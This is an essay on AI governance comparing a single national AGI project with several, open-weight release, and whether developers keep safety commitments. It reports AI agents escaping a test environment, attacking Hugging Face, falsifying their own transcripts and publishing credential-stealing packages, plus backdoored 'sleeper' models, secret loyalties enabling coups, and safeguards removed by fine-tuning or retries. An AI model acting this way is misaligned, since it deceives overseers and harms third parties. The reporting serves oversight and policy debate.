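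Senator Sanders' bill would give the companies the same large shareholder without merging them. That might slow the race, because a shareholder who owns half of every competitor gains little when one beats another. It would also make the companies less independent of each other and of the president who chose the board. The government would profit from the models it was supposed to regulate, and supporters of licensing see a similar conflict of interest in the companies. The Cato Institute (2026), a libertarian think tank, warns that both Sanders' and Trump's ideas could turn AI policy into "a vehicle for state control".

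### Racing, theft and power

Rose Hadshar and Tom Davidson compared one Western project with several in Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024). They agree that a merger would reduce racing between Western companies, but doubt it would do so by much. Regulation could also slow the companies, and competition gives them some reason to expose each other's mistakes and look more responsible than their rivals.

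The effect on the race with China is harder to predict. Pooling Western chips could lengthen America's lead, and a country with a long lead has time to stop for safety checks. But China might respond by merging its own companies, or try to slow the Americans down by blockading Taiwan. A single project might also be more bureaucratic and innovate less. Even if the lead grew, politicians who had created the project to beat China would find it hard to explain why it should stop.

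Hadshar and Davidson are also unsure whether a single project would reduce theft. It would be harder to steal from but a more attractive target, and the government could instead help to secure several companies. *America's Superintelligence Project* (Harris and Harris, 2025) has separate chapters on data centres, hardware and software suppliers, energy and staff, all of which a merged project would still have to protect. The Manhattan Project had military security and a single command, yet the physicist Klaus Fuchs gave the Soviet Union detailed information about the plutonium bomb.

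Theft can still be more likely with several projects, even if each is harder to rob. If a spy agency had a 50% chance of robbing one large project and a 33% chance of robbing each of three smaller ones, its chance of at least one success against the three would be 70%. To bring that down to 50%, each of the three would have to cut its own risk to about 21%. Government help might achieve this, but the overall risk would depend most on the weakest of the three.

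They are more confident that a single project would concentrate power. No competitor would have the expertise and the motive to expose its misconduct, and the project would have less reason to sell its best systems to everyone else. It would also work more closely with the government than any one of several companies could. Mainly because of this concentration of power, they tentatively judge that merging would do more harm than good, though they stress that nobody should be confident either way.

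Their judgement depends partly on how likely they think a catastrophe from misaligned AI is, which they put below 10%. Suppose the chance is 8% with several projects, and a single project would cut it by a quarter, to 6%. If a permanent dictatorship would be just as bad, merging the projects is a mistake if it raises the chance of one by more than two percentage points. For somebody who starts at 60%, the same proportional cut would lower the chance of catastrophe by 15 points, so they could reasonably accept a much greater risk of dictatorship.

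Hadshar and Davidson also point out that both arrangements need a competent government to go well. This weakens a common argument for merging, which compares a well-run project with badly regulated companies. A government that could run an AGI project wisely could probably regulate several companies quite well, and one that couldn't regulate them might be dangerous if it ran the only project.

### Coups and secret development

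Someone who wants to seize a country normally needs many helpers, and the attempt fails if enough soldiers and officials refuse. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue in *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025) that advanced AI could remove this protection by doing the helpers' work. A leader could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that obey only him. Insiders could train secret loyalties into systems that the army later adopts. Or a small group could keep the best AI for itself and use it to plan a coup, attack computer networks and invent weapons.

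A single project would make secret loyalties harder to discover, because few people outside it would know how to look for them. It would also leave nobody else with AI of similar strength. When several companies build advanced AI, one can refuse a request it thinks improper, as Anthropic did in its dispute with the Pentagon over military uses of its models. To do the same, the managers of a government project would have to refuse their own superiors.

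Some critics compare a single project to the One Ring in Tolkien's novels, which corrupts even people who want to use it for good. They argue that most people behave decently partly because they depend on others who can object, and that somebody with enough power no longer depends on anyone. The project would also attract people who wanted that power for themselves. Even if its leaders stayed kind, everyone else would depend on their goodwill. These are reasons for caution, but they don't rule out a single project, since the alternatives may be worse, and two or three very powerful projects could collude.

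Secrecy would make misconduct easier. Daniel Kokotajlo's *Training AGI in Secret Would Be Unsafe and Unethical* (2025) argues that a developer that hid its most advanced systems would increase the risks of both losing control of them and concentrating power. Only a few insiders could check whether the systems were safe, and outsiders wouldn't know there was anything to object to. Kokotajlo was writing mainly about companies, but governments can keep secrets for longer. Vice President Harry Truman didn't receive a full briefing on the Manhattan Project until he became president.

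This is awkward for supporters of a single project, who want it partly for its security. But a project can protect its weights without hiding everything else. In 2024 Kokotajlo and Dean Ball proposed in *Time* that developers disclose what their unreleased systems can do, what goals they train into them and why they think them safe, and that the law protect whistleblowers. Disclosing a breakthrough, though, shows foreign rivals what is possible and may make them hurry.

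### Could internal safeguards bind the leaders?

Hastings-Woodhouse takes no position on whether the US government should start an AGI project, but sets out how one could police itself. Any technician who saw an imminent danger could halt a training run through a designated colleague, who would have no contact with the model and so couldn't be manipulated by it. More senior people would have to approve a longer halt. Before each risky step, the project's engineers would have to make a case that it was safe, and a board of technical experts, with legal powers from Congress, would have to approve it by a supermajority.

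Other teams would check the engineers. Internal auditors, perhaps under a special inspector general, would look for failures in the safety work. A separate risk-monitoring team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage, so that the people who wanted to continue wouldn't be making that estimate. Intelligence about China would come from another group, because the builders would have a reason to exaggerate how close China was.

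The Manhattan Project shows why that last separation matters. It began out of fear of a German bomb, but by late 1944 Allied investigators had found that Germany was nowhere near building one. The physicist Joseph Rotblat left when he learned this, but the project continued, even after Germany surrendered. Other scientists objected to using the bomb on Japan, but the committee advising the president took technical advice from a panel of four physicists who were not full members, and it didn't have to follow their recommendations. Hastings-Woodhouse would make her experts' decisions binding.

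Her safeguards would help leaders who wanted to hear bad news, but other leaders could try to replace the people bringing it. One of her models for the board is the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, whose members the president nominates and the Senate confirms. In June 2025 President Trump fired one of its commissioners, Christopher Hanson. That January he had dismissed about 17 inspectors general without giving Congress the legally required 30 days' notice. A federal judge later found the dismissals unlawful but did not reinstate the inspectors general.

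Hastings-Woodhouse also wants a plan for an "internal coup", in which people inside the project use its AI to seize power. The response might include emergency shutdowns or military intervention. These measures could stop a group of engineers, but a president using the project to stay in office would command both the project and the army. She says the wider risks of concentrated power need serious attention but excludes them from her report. *The Manhattan Project Mindset* (Gibbons, 2026) compares the heads of AI companies to American presidents, who can order a nuclear launch on their own authority. A national AGI project could let one person make decisions about both AGI and nuclear launches.

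Internal safeguards are therefore better at preventing accidents than at preventing abuse by the leaders. Binding the leaders requires giving real power to someone they can't dismiss. Hadshar and Davidson suggest limiting a central project to initial training and safety tests, and requiring it to share with several companies models nearly as good as its best. Those companies could then sell the models and would have strong AI of their own. But the project could stop sharing once it was powerful enough to ignore the rule, whereas independent competitors wouldn't rely on it for their models. In a multinational project, each member could also host some of the chips, or hold one of several keys needed to run them, as in Buterin's soft pause.

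### The Baruch Plan

The United States proposed a multinational project of this kind for atomic energy in 1946, when it was the only country with atomic bombs. A committee led by Dean Acheson and David Lilienthal had concluded that inspectors couldn't reliably catch cheating by countries that ran their own plants for making bomb material. The committee proposed an international authority that would own the dangerous plants and control the supply of uranium. The authority would spread the plants among several countries, so a government that seized those on its own soil would gain only a limited advantage.

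Bernard Baruch, a financier, presented a revised version to the United Nations on 14 June. He added penalties for violators and insisted that no permanent member of the Security Council could use its veto to escape them.

The Soviet Union would have had to make its concessions first, accepting foreign control of its atomic industry and surveys of its uranium while the Americans still had their bombs. The United States would have stopped making bombs and disposed of its stock only after the controls were working. Five days later the Soviet delegate, Andrei Gromyko, proposed the reverse order. Countries would first ban atomic weapons and destroy existing ones within three months, and would negotiate controls separately. He also refused to give up the veto.

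Soviet leaders had reasons to refuse Baruch's terms besides wanting a bomb. Countries friendly to the United States had a majority in the United Nations, so Moscow expected them to dominate the authority. Inspectors travelling around the country could have gathered military secrets. And if the plan collapsed halfway, the Americans would still know how to build bombs. But Gromyko's terms would have required the Americans to destroy their atomic weapons with little more than Stalin's word that he wasn't making any. In December the UN's atomic energy commission approved the American approach by ten votes to none, with the Soviet Union and Poland abstaining, but the plan could not take effect without Soviet agreement. The Soviet Union tested its own bomb in August 1949.

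Better terms might not have saved the plan, because Stalin had ordered an all-out effort in August 1945 to build a bomb, and historians disagree about whether he would have accepted any arrangement that stopped it. Still, the dispute over who should go first would return if the United States invited China into an AGI project today. It might be harder to settle now, because the Americans could have dismantled their bombs in front of witnesses, whereas nobody can prove that they have deleted every copy of a model's weights.

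A coalition of democracies wouldn't need China to join, but it would need China not to interfere while the members gained the power to disarm China. Forethought accepts that excluded countries might steal the model weights, neglect safety to catch up, or attack. The coalition's promise to respect their sovereignty would have the same weakness as Baruch's promise to give up the bomb, because the coalition would have to keep its word after becoming strong enough to break it.

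Smaller, simultaneous steps would let each side risk less. The United States and China could each put a tenth of their AI chips under joint control, check that the other had done the same, and then repeat the exchange. A side that was cheated at the first step would still have nine-tenths of its chips. But this would work only while both governments were far from building superintelligence, because a country that had already trained a superintelligence in secret could hand over all of its declared chips and keep its advantage.

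## Releasing model weights to everyone

Supporters of open release fear the power a single project would hold, and they don't want a company or regulator to have that power either. They would publish the weights so that everybody has the model.

### The case against gatekeepers

Jeremy Howard makes the strongest version of the argument in *AI Safety and the Age of Dislightenment* (2023). Howard co-founded fast.ai, which teaches people to build AI, and wrote it in response to *Frontier AI Regulation*, the paper that proposed licensing.

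He argues that nobody can build a general-purpose model that people can't misuse, just as nobody can build such a computer or pen. A regulator who insists on safety must therefore deny the public the model itself and allow only a restricted service such as ChatGPT. The company's staff still have the whole model, so they can retrain it, study its internals and use it to build a better one, which customers can't. If AI becomes the most powerful technology in history, those few people gain power over everyone else, perhaps including the regulator.

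Howard argues that restricting access to model weights creates the danger it was supposed to prevent. People who want power will try to get the full model by joining the company or the licensing agency, or by stealing the weights. Large organisations will train their own. Howard thought GPT-4 might have cost about $100 million, which any of the world's 2,000 largest companies could have afforded. The public would have only the restricted service to defend itself with. Howard accepts that if AI progress stalls, licensing would be merely unnecessary. His argument against restriction gets stronger as AI gets more powerful, although most people see greater power as a reason for tighter control.

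Lazar, Howard and Narayanan (2023), in *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?*, think the greatest risks have historically come from people who used their control of a technology to gather wealth and power, and that the executives warning of extinction were well placed to do the same. They also expect harm from a "rogue human" using AI long before harm from a rogue AI. But this last point is also a reason to worry about open release, since published weights would give the rogue human a model that no company supervises.

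In *The Open-Weight Paradox*, Gomes (2026), an adviser to the government of Brazil's Federal District, takes the perspective of countries that can't train advanced models. Only 39 countries host public cloud data centres, and only 30 of those offer AI chips. Elsewhere, people can download a model or depend on a foreign company's service. Gomes argues that restricting downloads without offering an alternative would push people towards smuggled chips, offshore providers and unapproved tools, whose use nobody can check.

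His evidence for this is mixed. He cites chip smuggling, which is real, but he also relies on a survey in which 69% of organisations knew or suspected that employees were using banned public AI tools. Those employees were breaking office rules, which is weak evidence of what would happen if governments restricted weights.

### What happens when a developer publishes weights

Meta released Muse Spark Open in October 2026. The model has 816 billion weights, which would fill 816 gigabytes at one byte each. Meta's *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) describes running it on two desktop computers with up to 512 gigabytes of memory each.

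The developer uploads the model's weights to a public site, and other people download them. Because these people can run the model on their own machines, the developer has no record of what they ask and no account to close. Competing companies can also host the model for people who lack the hardware to run it, so no single company can cut those users off.

Anyone can inspect released weights, and some safety research is impossible without them. But the weights don't include the training data, and nobody can tell from them how a model will behave in every situation. In 2024, researchers at Anthropic trained models to write secure code when told the year was 2023 and to insert flaws when told it was 2024. Standard safety training didn't reliably remove this behaviour. A hospital that downloads a model can test it, but the hospital still has to trust whoever trained the model not to have hidden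 similar behaviour in it.

Users can fine-tune the model on their own examples. A court could teach it local law this way. Fine-tuning can also remove safeguards. Gomes cites a 2024 experiment in which ten harmful examples were enough, at a cost of less than $0.20. Sometimes users can get past safeguards without fine-tuning. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) tested the hacking abilities of recent open models for *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*. When DeepSeek's V4-Pro refused a task, the testers got past the refusal by trying again a few times.

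Gomes notes that the ten-example attack also worked on a closed model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, through OpenAI's own fine-tuning service. He concludes that restricting weights doesn't address the real weakness. That goes too far, because OpenAI can screen the examples customers upload, suspend accounts and block the attack for all users once it discovers it. A developer can't do any of this with copies of a model that other people have downloaded.

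A developer that releases a model's weights cannot get the copies back. If it learns after release that the model helps people make a pathogen, it can publish a safer version, but nobody has to switch. A company that keeps a model closed can still publish it later, so uncertainty about the dangers is a reason to wait, even for somebody who expects the model to prove safe.

### What supporters assume about the public

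Howard trusts the public because he thinks most people are not "Bad Guys" and will use the models to create and protect. He compares this trust to the Enlightenment's gamble on giving everyone an education and a vote.

He is almost certainly right that well-meaning users would outnumber attackers, but they would also have to stop the attacks. Suppose ten million people can run a model, and one in a million wants to use it for mass murder. If each of those ten attackers has a 1% chance of succeeding, the chance that at least one does is almost 10%. To bring that down to 1%, defenders would have to stop about nine in ten of the attacks that would otherwise have worked, and having millions of defenders doesn't guarantee that. The comparison with voting fails because a well-meaning majority can't undo the release of a pathogen the way it can outvote a malicious voter.

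Meta's *The Future is for Everyone*, an August 2026 essay signed by Mark Zuckerberg, gives a reason to think defenders would win. Zuckerberg writes that if one person had a superintelligent lawyer, they could win cases they deserved to lose, but if everyone had one, courts would be fairer than they are now. He expects wide access to favor defenders in computer security too, partly because police forces and armies will have more computing power than criminals and can get more out of the same model.

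The lawyers' example depends on a judge who hears both sides before anything happens, but attackers don't have to wait for a hearing. If computing power decides who wins, publishing weights also does less to equalise power than Howard hopes. If one copy of a model needs eight data-centre chips, a company with 100,000 chips can run 12,500 copies, while most people who download the weights can't run one at that speed.

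Zuckerberg's balance also requires AI systems to obey their users. Anthony Aguirre, who runs the Future of Life Institute, asked how Meta or anyone else could control something far smarter than themselves (Chan and Ortutay, 2026, *Mark Zuckerberg writes 6,500-word essay calling concentration the biggest AI risk*). If a published model turned against its users, nobody could shut down every copy.

### Meta's change of policy

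Open release also depends on a sponsor that can afford to train a powerful model and is willing to give it away. Supporters talk less about this sponsor than about the public, but they have to trust it too, because if it stops publishing, everyone else is left with old models.

For several years, Meta was the main American sponsor of open release. In a July 2024 letter, Zuckerberg argued that open-source AI was necessary for a good future and would keep power from concentrating in a few companies. He was open that it also served Meta, which didn't make its money by selling access to models and didn't want to depend on a competitor's technology. A year later, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source" because of the risks of superintelligence (Nolan, 2025, *Zuckerberg says Meta needs to be ‘careful’*).

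The August 2026 essay returned to the earlier theme, calling a balance of power the foundation of safety. Meta released the weights of a small model, Muse Glimmer, the same day, and those of Muse Spark Open in October. But it is keeping its more advanced Muse Wonder closed. *Meta expands its AI offering with open weight model Muse Spark Open* (Kitson, 2026) reports that Alexandr Wang, who leads Meta's AI work, cited security and performance as reasons the company generally doesn't open its most advanced technology.

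Meta's present policy is therefore to publish good models and keep the best one. That may well be prudent, but it leaves the inequality Howard was worried about, because Meta's staff can use a better model than everyone else. Much of what the essay promises is a personal agent supplied by Meta rather than weights. The agent would have free versions, and people who want more computing would bid for it at auction. Howard describes this kind of service as a small window into the full model.

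Meta also decides when a model is safe enough to publish. Muse Spark Open met the thresholds in Meta's own safety framework, and its licence limits commercial use. Zuckerberg has said Meta's independent board will approve the safety criteria for releases and review compliance, according to Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026). But he controls a majority of shareholder votes, so he can replace directors who disagree with him.

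The marketing news site PPC Land found that Zuckerberg's essay uses "balance of power" 23 times but never mentions advertising, which pays for Meta's models and brought in $59.36 billion in a single quarter. His argument could still be right, but Meta's commercial interests suggest when his support for open release might weaken. A company that trails its competitors, as Meta has, gains by giving away what they sell, and would have less reason to do so if it took the lead. Keeping Muse Wonder closed fits both that explanation and a sincere worry about safety equally well.

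### Dependence on Chinese developers

The strongest open models now come mainly from China. In July 2026 the Beijing start-up Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3, which has 2.8 trillion parameters (Yan 2026, *China reshapes global AI landscape with trillion-parameter open-weight models*). The Chinese companies Z.ai and DeepSeek also publish their weights. The French company Mistral has a trillion-parameter model, Large 4, and Meta claims only that Muse Spark Open is the most capable American open model. Someone who chooses open weights to avoid depending on OpenAI or the US government may end up depending on China for the next version.

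The Chinese government hasn't decided how open it wants the country's AI models to be. In a July speech, Xi Jinping called for open source but also for security and control. Webster (2026), in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*, warns against treating the call for open source as settled policy. That same month, officials were discussing with Alibaba, ByteDance and Z.ai limits on foreign access to the best models, according to The Straits Times' *Beijing is looking at curbing overseas access to China’s top AI models* (2026).

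On 16 October two Chinese ministries proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies. The draft would ban exports of the core technology of large models trained on sensitive national data, while companies that followed the rules could still export technologies classed as restricted, according to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026). EconoTimes' *China Proposes AI Cyber Export Controls as GLM-5.3 Weights Go Public* (2026) noted that the draft would also ban exports of technology for generating malicious code and restrict exports of tools for finding software flaws. Z.ai's newest model was already downloadable by then. The Straits Times' *No, China isn’t killing its open AI (yet)* (2026) concluded that Beijing was making clear that it could cut off the supply of open models, without actually doing so.

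No export ban can take Kimi K3 away from people who already have it, so the irreversibility of a release protects users as well as attackers. That protection lasts only as long as an old model remains useful.

### How far behind open models are

The research group Epoch AI published the most recent comparison on 16 October 2026. According to Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, the best open model for hacking, scored where the best closed models had stood six to seven months earlier. Other measurements give somewhat different gaps:

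| Measurement | What it compared | How far open models trailed |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, October 2025 | General ability | About 3 months |
| Epoch AI, May 2026 | General ability | 4 months |
| AISI, July 2026 | Hacking | 4 to 7 months |
| Epoch AI, October 2026 | Hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The tests differ too much to show a trend. *How far behind are open models?* used 17 benchmarks and found a gap of four to six months on those with public questions and eight to ten months on those with private ones. The gap may be smaller on public questions because they end up in training data. All these figures compare released models, so they exclude any that the leading companies use only internally.

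A short gap between the best closed models and open ones is good for anyone who shares Howard's fear of concentrated power, because outsiders are never far behind, but it leaves defenders less time to prepare. AISI describes the gap as time for people with access to the best closed models to fix weaknesses before attackers get similar abilities without the safeguards. The open models are also cheaper. In a simulated attack on a company network, Z.ai's GLM-5.2 got about as far as Anthropic's Opus 4.5, at an estimated $46 a run instead of $85.

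### Public funding and delayed release

Governments could reduce dependence on Meta and Beijing by paying for open models. Matt Lane of the digital-rights group Fight for the Future, who agrees with Zuckerberg about the value of open source, told the Associated Press that it needs support beyond corporate interests. Precedents include BLOOM, which was trained on a French public supercomputer, and Apertus, which Swiss public institutions released in 2025 with its weights, training data and code. Publishing the data lets outsiders check much more than they can with weights alone. But the largest Apertus model has 70 billion parameters, a fortieth of Kimi K3's total.

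A government that paid for a frontier model could also cut the budget, or keep the best version for its army. That risk would be lower if several governments funded separate models, since one could keep publishing after another stopped. Public funding would not reduce misuse, because users can remove a released model's safeguards just as easily whoever paid for it.

Delayed release deals with misuse more directly. A developer would first offer a model as a supervised service and publish the weights later, once defenders had used it to find and fix weaknesses. The benefit depends on how fast the defenders work. If they fix 15% of the remaining weaknesses each month, 38% are left after six months and 14% after a year. If they fix only 3% a month, 69% are left after a year, and the delay has done little except prolong the developer's advantage.

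Somebody also has to choose the length of the delay and enforce it. An American rule wouldn't bind Z.ai, so the capable developer least willing to wait would in effect set the date for everyone. Zuckerberg proposes instead that companies give the government early versions of their models during training, so its engineers can start fixing weaknesses sooner. This is sensible for defence, but it would give officials better AI than the public has, and in the same essay he lists government tyranny among the dangers.

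### If attack is easier than defence

Computer security is the best case for open release, because one person can find a flaw, another can fix it, and everyone can install the fix. Yet Epoch AI reported in October that GLM-5.3 had turned security fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks before users received the update. Firefox's developers publish code changes before they ship them, so the model could work backwards from the fix to the flaw. It did this for six releases, at about $1,000 each. Faster updates would give attackers less time, but many hospitals and factories take months to install them.

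Biological attacks are harder still to defend against, because people can't be patched like software, and a new vaccine takes months to make and distribute even if AI designs it in a day. Zuckerberg replies that people have been able to make harmful compounds for decades and rarely have, perhaps because there is little money in it. That offers some reassurance that few people want to make them, but less about the few who wanted to and lacked the skill, which a capable model would supply.

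Howard's proposal doesn't require defenders to win every contest. He would leave models alone and protect the places where they can do damage, for example by securing the machines that print DNA, regulating dangerous uses and making people disclose when they connect AI to sensitive infrastructure. He thinks this would be much less work than policing the world's computers, and he is probably right. But his plan needs competent regulators and honest equipment makers, so it still relies on institutions, though less powerful ones than a licensing board. The protections would also have to be in place before the weights are released.

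He concedes that open source is no "silver bullet" and that the balance between defending society and letting it defend itself is "precariously delicate". He takes this as a reason not to rush into regulation, which can be hard to undo. It is an even better reason not to rush into publishing a dangerous model, which can't be recalled the way a bad law can be repealed. In 2023 he thought there was plenty of time, and cited an estimate that transformative AI had less than a 1% chance of arriving by 2043. By April 2026, according to AISI, two closed models had made such large jumps in hacking ability that they prompted international warnings.

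If attackers do have the advantage, Howard could still argue that a few people with exclusive control of AI would be worse than many people misusing it, and that thieves would get the weights anyway. Someone who expects gatekeepers to become tyrants could reasonably accept this weaker argument, but they could no longer claim that openness makes everyone safer, only that it is the smaller danger. Whether release is worth the risk also depends on the model. Publishing one that finds software flaws may be worth it when publishing one that can guide a novice through making a pathogen is not, but whoever decides which models to publish would again be a gatekeeper.

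Gomes hopes to avoid the choice by controlling chips instead of weights. Anyone could download a model, but chips would produce verifiable records of what they ran and limit work that lacked such records. An international body loosely modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency would oversee the system. Open release would then depend on the same chip makers and inspectors as compute monitoring. The system would also have to cover far more machines than compute monitoring does, because Muse Spark Open already runs on two desktop computers, which a monitor looking for large training runs can ignore.

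## Whether AI developers keep their safety commitments

Supporters of a pause, licensing, compute monitoring or a single project want to take decisions away from AI companies because they don't trust the companies to police themselves. Since 2023 the companies have made many public safety promises, and several groups have checked how well the companies kept them.

### Scoring the promises

In July 2023, seven companies made eight commitments to the White House, including promises to test models before release, protect model weights and develop ways to label AI-generated content. Nine more companies signed later. *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?* (2025) scored all sixteen companies against a detailed rubric, using only their public disclosures. OpenAI scored 83%, and Apple, the last to sign, scored 13%. The average was a little over 50%. The companies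 did worst on protecting model weights, where eleven of them scored zero.

A company that scored zero for protecting its model weights may have guarded them well but published nothing about how. When MIT Technology Review asked the first seven signatories about their progress in July 2024, they cited work such as outside testing and watermarks for AI-generated images. But the White House hadn't set up a way to monitor the promises, and the wording was often so vague that nobody could say what would fulfil them. The scores are therefore better evidence that the public couldn't check the promises than that the companies broke them.

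Sixteen companies made more specific commitments in Seoul in May 2024, and four more joined later. Each promised to publish a safety framework by February 2025, setting out the level at which it would consider risks intolerable. It also promised not to develop or deploy a model if it couldn't keep the risks below that level. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates frontier models, counted twelve companies with published frameworks in 2025, or 60% of the signatories. Elon Musk's xAI published a draft on time and promised a final version within three months, but took about six.

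A developer can also publish a safety framework and then fail to follow it. In August 2025, sixty British politicians accused Google of breaking the Seoul commitments by releasing Gemini 2.5 Pro weeks before it published safety information about the model. Google replied that it was fulfilling the commitments and that the model had passed rigorous checks, including some by outside testers.

The Future of Life Institute's AI Safety Index grades a wider range of conduct. For the December 2025 edition, a panel of outside experts graded eight companies on 35 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a questionnaire. Anthropic and OpenAI got a C+, Google DeepMind got a C, and the other five got a D or D−. None got better than a D for its plans to keep control of extremely capable AI. Google DeepMind had said its safety work went well beyond what the previous edition captured.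 The institute campaigns for a ban on superintelligence, so its idea of an adequate plan is stricter than the companies'. The index's ranking of the companies is probably more reliable than its grades.

Companies differ so much that a good score for OpenAI is little evidence of how xAI or DeepSeek will behave, and one reckless developer may be enough to cause a catastrophe. A law therefore has to work on the lowest-scoring companies, so Brennan and Buchanan's argument for writing contracts as if the builder were a crook applies here.

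### When a promise became expensive

A company that changes a promise may simply have learned something. The change is a reasoned revision if the company announces it openly, explains what it has learned, and offers outsiders something that protects them about as well. If the promise still stands and the company doesn't do what it said, it has broken the promise. Several of the best-known cases are somewhere in between:

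| Promise | What happened | Judgement |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, 2023: a fifth of the computing power it had secured so far would go to research on controlling superintelligence | The team never received that much, according to a May 2024 report in Fortune, and OpenAI disbanded it | Broken |
| Anthropic: a security standard for its riskier models | In May 2025, about a week before the standard first applied, Anthropic narrowed it to exclude theft by sophisticated insiders | Weakened as it came due |
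| OpenAI: strict safeguards for high-risk models | Since April 2025, OpenAI may relax them if a competitor releases such a model without similar safeguards, provided it says so publicly | Weakened openly, with conditions |
| Anthropic, 2023: it would stop training stronger models if its safeguards fell behind | Anthropic dropped the promise in February 2026 | Weakened openly, with reasons |

The last of these was the most important, because Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy was the leading example of a company binding itself. Its third version abandons the unilateral commitment to slow or stop when Anthropic can't give enough assurance about the risks. Mowshowitz writes in *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3* that the policy is now mostly a promise to publish regular risk reports and a safety roadmap, and to let senior executives, the board and the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust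 veto big advances in capability. Anthropic can change the contents at any time, so he concludes that the policy depends on trust.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that the company wouldn't help anyone by stopping training while its competitors went ahead. That is a serious reason, and supporters of a pause make the same argument for a treaty. But the new policy is hard to reconcile with the Seoul commitment, which Anthropic signed and which made no exception for what competitors did. Anthropic was open about the change and its reasons, but the change left outsiders with less protection than before.

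In October 2026 Nathan Calvin, an AI safety advocate, listed this change among nine complaints against Anthropic. *Anthropic Versus Anthropic* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reprints the reply from its chief executive, Dario Amodei, who defended the new policy as necessary for flexibility and conceded that the company had handled some other matters badly. He also listed safety measures that had cost Anthropic money: supporting California's SB 53 when regulation was unpopular, putting very strict biological safeguards on its models, delaying its Mythos model and refusing some of the Pentagon's terms.

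These sacrifices are good evidence that Anthropic sometimes puts safety ahead of revenue. But Anthropic decided on each one at the time and could have decided otherwise. For outsiders, a promise it couldn't withdraw would be better evidence of what the company will do next year, with stronger models and new shareholders.

Companies also seem to promise less when a promise is enforceable. SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. In May, OpenAI (2026) published a separate document for this purpose, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, and said that its older Preparedness Framework included internal practices that went beyond the law. The new document covers released models, but it covers models used internally only in some cases. One of Calvin's complaints is that Anthropic's equivalent has no binding provisions on internal use. Some caution is natural when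 a mistake could bring a fine, but internal models caused some of the most serious incidents of 2026.

### METR's reviews of Anthropic

Anthropic has let outsiders examine its safety claims in unusual detail. Its *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, argues that its models are unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting against human interests. According to the report, the models probably can't do much serious harm without people noticing, they are unlikely to be severely misaligned, and if they are, monitoring and other safeguards will probably prevent the worst outcomes. *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), from ai.rud.is, notes that the company raised its rating of this risk from "very low" to "low".

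METR reviewed Anthropic's argument about misalignment in high-stakes settings in October. The reviewers worked only from Anthropic's internal version of its Risk Report and called their review relatively lightweight (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed parts of it but did neither, and METR changed none of its conclusions before publication.

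Their best guess was that the risk as of July had indeed been low. They based this mainly on the models' limited abilities, and much less on Anthropic's alignment training and safeguards. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and were not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

METR therefore accepted the first layer of the argument but doubted the others. This reassurance is fragile because the first layer weakens as models improve, and Anthropic itself lists sudden changes in ability among the report's limitations. Once a model can do serious harm covertly, people have to rely on its alignment and the monitoring.

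The internal version also contained examples that Anthropic had withheld from the public, and these led METR to think the monitoring was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Someone who read only the public report would have trusted the monitoring too much, even if everything in it was true. Anthropic may have had good reasons for withholding the examples, since describing a gap in monitoring could help someone exploit it.

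METR has also reached similar verdicts on the parts of Anthropic's reports about AI automating research. In May, METR (2026) agreed that the risk from Claude Opus 4.6 was very low but said it would probably have disagreed based on Anthropic's evidence alone. Anthropic had relied on a small staff survey and counted one missing answer as a "no". In November, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the July models was low, but thought it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's own early warning threshold. In all three reviews, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall risk estimate but found a weakness in how the company had judged its own models.

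In *An update on independent evaluators* (2026), Anthropic announced that it was giving a METR team better access, similar to an employee's. Yet when the team assessed how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, the company redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) quotes Anthropic's explanation that the redactions were to remove "confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR could still publish its main conclusions and disclose the redactions. This is much better than a secret review, but readers now have to trust METR instead of Anthropic about evidence they can't see.

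Gyges (2026), in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?*, argues that METR isn't a meaningful check on the company. METR has acknowledged that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it works in a shared building that hosts some of those employees. Gyges adds that METR has too few staff and that Anthropic could revoke any authority it has. The last point is the strongest. METR's criticisms suggest that social ties haven't silenced it, but it can't make Anthropic change anything, and Anthropic could end the arrangement if it disliked the findings.

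### Incidents that regulators may not have heard about

In July 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment during a hacking evaluation and broke into some systems at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. About 1,200 agents were involved, 700 took part in the attack, and some falsified their own transcripts. OpenAI disclosed the incident to the public and to the European Union's AI Office.

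Two other incidents came to light later. In May, OpenAI's agents flooded RubyGems, a public library of software packages, with hundreds of packages, some of which tried to steal users' credentials. The other incident was a breach of an Australian government health portal in June. The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI), which researches how law should deal with advanced AI, says in *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* that OpenAI did not report the RubyGems incident to the AI Office and has not said whether it reported the breach.

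This doesn't show that OpenAI broke the law. The EU's AI Act defines a serious incident as one that causes harm such as death, serious disruption of critical infrastructure or serious damage to property, which may mean only physical property. The EU's code of practice, which OpenAI signed voluntarily, also covers serious cybersecurity breaches, but it is unclear how serious a breach must be. The act also may not apply to a model that a company uses only internally. LawAI thinks these uncertainties may partly explain why OpenAI didn't report the RubyGems incident. It worries that companies will choose the narrowest reading, and recommends rules that name observable events, such as a model getting around its developer's controls.

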